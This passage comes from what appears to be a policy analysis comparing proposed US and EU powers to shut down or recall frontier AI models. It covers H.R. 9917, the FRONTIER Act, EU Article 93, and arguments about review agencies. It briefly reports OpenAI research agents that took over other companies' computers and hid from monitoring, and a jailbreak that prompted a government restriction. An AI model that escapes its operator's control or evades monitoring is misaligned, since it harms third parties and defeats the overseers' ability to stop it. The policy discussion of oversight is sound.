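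An order would have made little difference in any case, because the department could not have issued one until somebody identified the agents, and by then OpenAI was already stopping them. The duty to maintain shutdown tools might have helped more. OpenAI took about ten days from the first alert to find and stop every version of its research model. A rule requiring companies to track all running copies could shorten that time if it covered unreleased models.

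The bill mostly does not cover open-weight models. A developer that only publishes weights does not clearly offer a service "similar" to hosting, and may earn far less than $500 million from them. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting such a model could be covered, but an order to that company would not affect customers who had downloaded their own copies.

### Competing American proposals

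The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power. Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Commerce could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. This bill fits the Hugging Face case better because it expressly covers internal use and does not require a prior incident.

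Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead leave the shutdown decision to the company. Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who decides on a shutdown | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
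| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | An emergency | Blocked in the Senate |
| California expert panel | State officials | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | Recommendation |

The California proposal comes from four experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom. They also want developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Requiring a demonstration would be useful because a company may not discover that its shutdown tools miss some copies of a model until it tries them.

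A California law could conflict with a federal one. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office later outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but had not published its text by late November.

On 26 November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His party will then control both chambers, and House Democrats have elected him their caucus chair. President Trump is the larger obstacle. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". Before the midterm elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won.

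Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects some bipartisan openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

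### The European power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, comply with their duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The power has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 93*), but it is unclear whether the Commission has used it.

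Only the Commission can enforce these rules, through its AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) notes. It would normally start by requesting documents. It can then evaluate the model itself or use independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can require access to the model and its source code. Before requesting a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Under *Article 93*, if the model poses a systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic reached a similar outcome with the US Commerce Department in June, but through private talks and letters.

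The Commission may be able to act faster than these steps suggest. It can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 does not set that condition for withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The dialogue is also optional. Providers have the right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days' notice, whereas Anthropic had only hours in June. The Commission can shorten the notice period in urgent cases.

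Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The American bill's $20 million a day would reach that amount in 75 days.

For a hosted model, restriction or recall would mean ending access for users in the EU. The provider could keep serving the rest of the world, though some EU users would get around the block. It could cut off access more selectively than Anthropic could under the June order, because it would have to check only customers' locations, not their citizenship.

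The meaning of recall is less clear for published weights. The Act defines recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it, but has no separate definition for models. A developer could do little more than delete the files from download sites and ask users to stop using them. The Commission might accept that as compliance, since the definition covers measures that aim at this result even if they fail.

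The Commission would have more effect if it acted before publication or soon after. The definition of "making available" reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes supplying a model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, so a company that gives its weights away can still come under Article 93.

### The case for a statutory power

The US government has already shown that it can take a leading model offline, so a statute would mainly determine when and how it may do so. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes written notice, a chance to fix the problem, set deadlines and an appeal. She compares a jailbreak to an ordinary software flaw, which researchers usually report privately so that the maker can fix it before it is made public. She also wants a standard scale for rating jailbreaks, so that "severe risk"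 means the same thing to regulators and developers.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Congress must create both an emergency power and an agency able to judge the evidence. An agency without the power has to rely on unsuitable laws, as Commerce did, and if no agency can evaluate the evidence, the power leads to orders that nobody has checked. H.R. 9917 would not solve the second problem, because the Secretary could act without any independent test of the claim.

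His agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat emerged later, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish or file a written decision within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Its response would depend on what it found:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
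| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on deployment, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and compulsory fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

In June, Anthropic would have put the jailbreak in the first row of the scale, and David Sacks, who spoke of a "cyber weapon", would have put it in the last. The scale would have been useful only if a credible body decided which rating applied. Fable 5 might not have been restored any sooner, because a temporary order under Rasser's deadlines could have lasted into July, and Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June. The main benefit would have been a narrower restriction and a written reason for it.

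Critics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in 72 hours. Rasser answers that the agency would be checking one claim against tests it had run before release. This is plausible for a repeatable jailbreak, but it depends on the agency having enough staff. He wants to build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing testing body, which has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year.

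Another objection is that companies might capture the agency. Rasser replies that the present system is already open to corporate influence, because the June shutdown began when Amazon, which he describes as a competitor, reported privately to a cabinet secretary. He would protect the agency with fixed terms for its leaders, conflict-of-interest rules and several competing outside evaluators. Competition could increase corporate influence, though, if developers chose their own evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. The California panel suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, which would remove much of that pressure.

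### Misuse, disruption and models out of reach

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 is clear about who would trigger it, but much less clear about when its use would be justified, because it defines loss of control so broadly.

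A broad definition would make misuse easier. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was far more likely to use the bill "in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack with it. One federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which supports his concern. Appeals under H.R. 9917 would go to the D.C. Circuit, which read a similar law broadly when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion, so court review may be a weaker safeguard than supporters might claim. Congress would protect companies better by narrowing the definition and adding an expiry date than by relying on judges to limit the power.

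Thierer also fears that companies would do only the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. That could happen if CISA set weak rules, but before July, competition had not led OpenAI to create a company-wide way to halt its tests.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature, and would rather make monitoring compulsory. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". OpenAI's agents did take over other companies' computers, but OpenAI could still stop them. Gates is right to put monitoring first, since most of OpenAI's delay came before the first alert. But monitoring helps only if somebody can stop every copy, so a law should require both.

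Senator Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was too broad, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue and computing thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exclude most such products, but the bill would still cover the hosted model that a hospital's software might depend on. If Homeland Security stopped that model, the hospital would lose its software unless it had a fallback. The bill could reduce this risk by requiring the Secretary to consider essential services before each order.

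Shutdowns may also drive customers to models that no American authority can stop. Rasser argues that a scheduled review would do less harm than sudden cut-offs because companies could plan for it. Rasser also argues that foreign buyers might come to value an American security certificate. This argument seems reasonable for customers who fear surprises, but it would not satisfy a government worried mainly that Washington has the power at all.

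Maldonado proposes to deal with this problem by requiring the government to show, before it restricts a closed American model, that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the same dangerous capability. If they do, attackers could switch to them, and the restriction would bring little security. Under this test, the government would have had to answer Anthropic's claim in June that other models could reproduce the jailbreak's results, although Anthropic's published examples included its own Haiku 4.5, which is neither open-weight nor foreign.

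The result would depend on how the government described the capability. A restriction on turning browser flaws into complete attacks might pass the test, because the leading American models were well ahead of Kimi K3 at this, even if a restriction on finding minor flaws would fail. The result would also change as open-weight models improved, so an order that was justified in July might not be by December.

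The test suits misuse of a model by people, but not a system that escapes its operator's control. An agent that hides from monitoring and attacks other companies is dangerous even if an open-weight model could do the same. A statute could therefore require officials to make the comparison with open-weight models before issuing an order about misuse, but let them stop a runaway system without it.
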